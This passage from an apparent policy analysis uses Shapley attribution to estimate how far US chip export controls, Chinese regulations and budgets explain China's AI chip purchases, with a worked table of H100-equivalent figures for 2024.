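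The answer changes again if Beijing adopted its rules because of the US controls. A world without the controls would then not have had the Chinese rules either, so the two count as one cause. Removing both raises purchases from 0.1 million to the budget limit of 2.5 million, and by either method the controls are responsible for the whole 2.4 million difference. Their Shapley share of the gap with the United States rises from 33% to 62%. The earlier evidence suggests that the controls led to some of Beijing's rules but not all, so the best answer for 2026 is somewhere between these extremes.

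Shapley shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose the analyst lists low profits and expensive borrowing as two separate causes, either of which would have kept purchases at 2.5 million. The last slice is then divided among four causes instead of three. The US controls' part of the gap falls from 3.3 to 2.7 million and capital's rises from 2.5 to 3.75 million, even though the underlying facts are the same.

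Before 2025 there is another complication, because the US rules limited the speed of each chip and not the number of chips. A company with twice the money could have bought twice as many H20s, provided Nvidia could make them. The controls therefore worked more like a price increase than a cap. In 2024, Chinese companies paid about $80,000 per H100e for H20s, while Nvidia's AI chips cost about $30,000 per H100e on average. With roughly $12 billion to spend, or twice that, they could have bought:

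| Budget | With the controls | Without the controls |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 0.15 million H100e | 0.40 million H100e |
| $24 billion | 0.30 million H100e | 0.80 million H100e |

Removing the controls alone adds 0.25 million H100e, and doubling the budget alone adds 0.15 million. Doing both adds 0.65 million, of which the Shapley method assigns 58% to the controls and 42% to the budget. A larger budget would have helped Chinese developers in 2024 even with the controls in force, but in 2026 it could not have bought them any more H200s.
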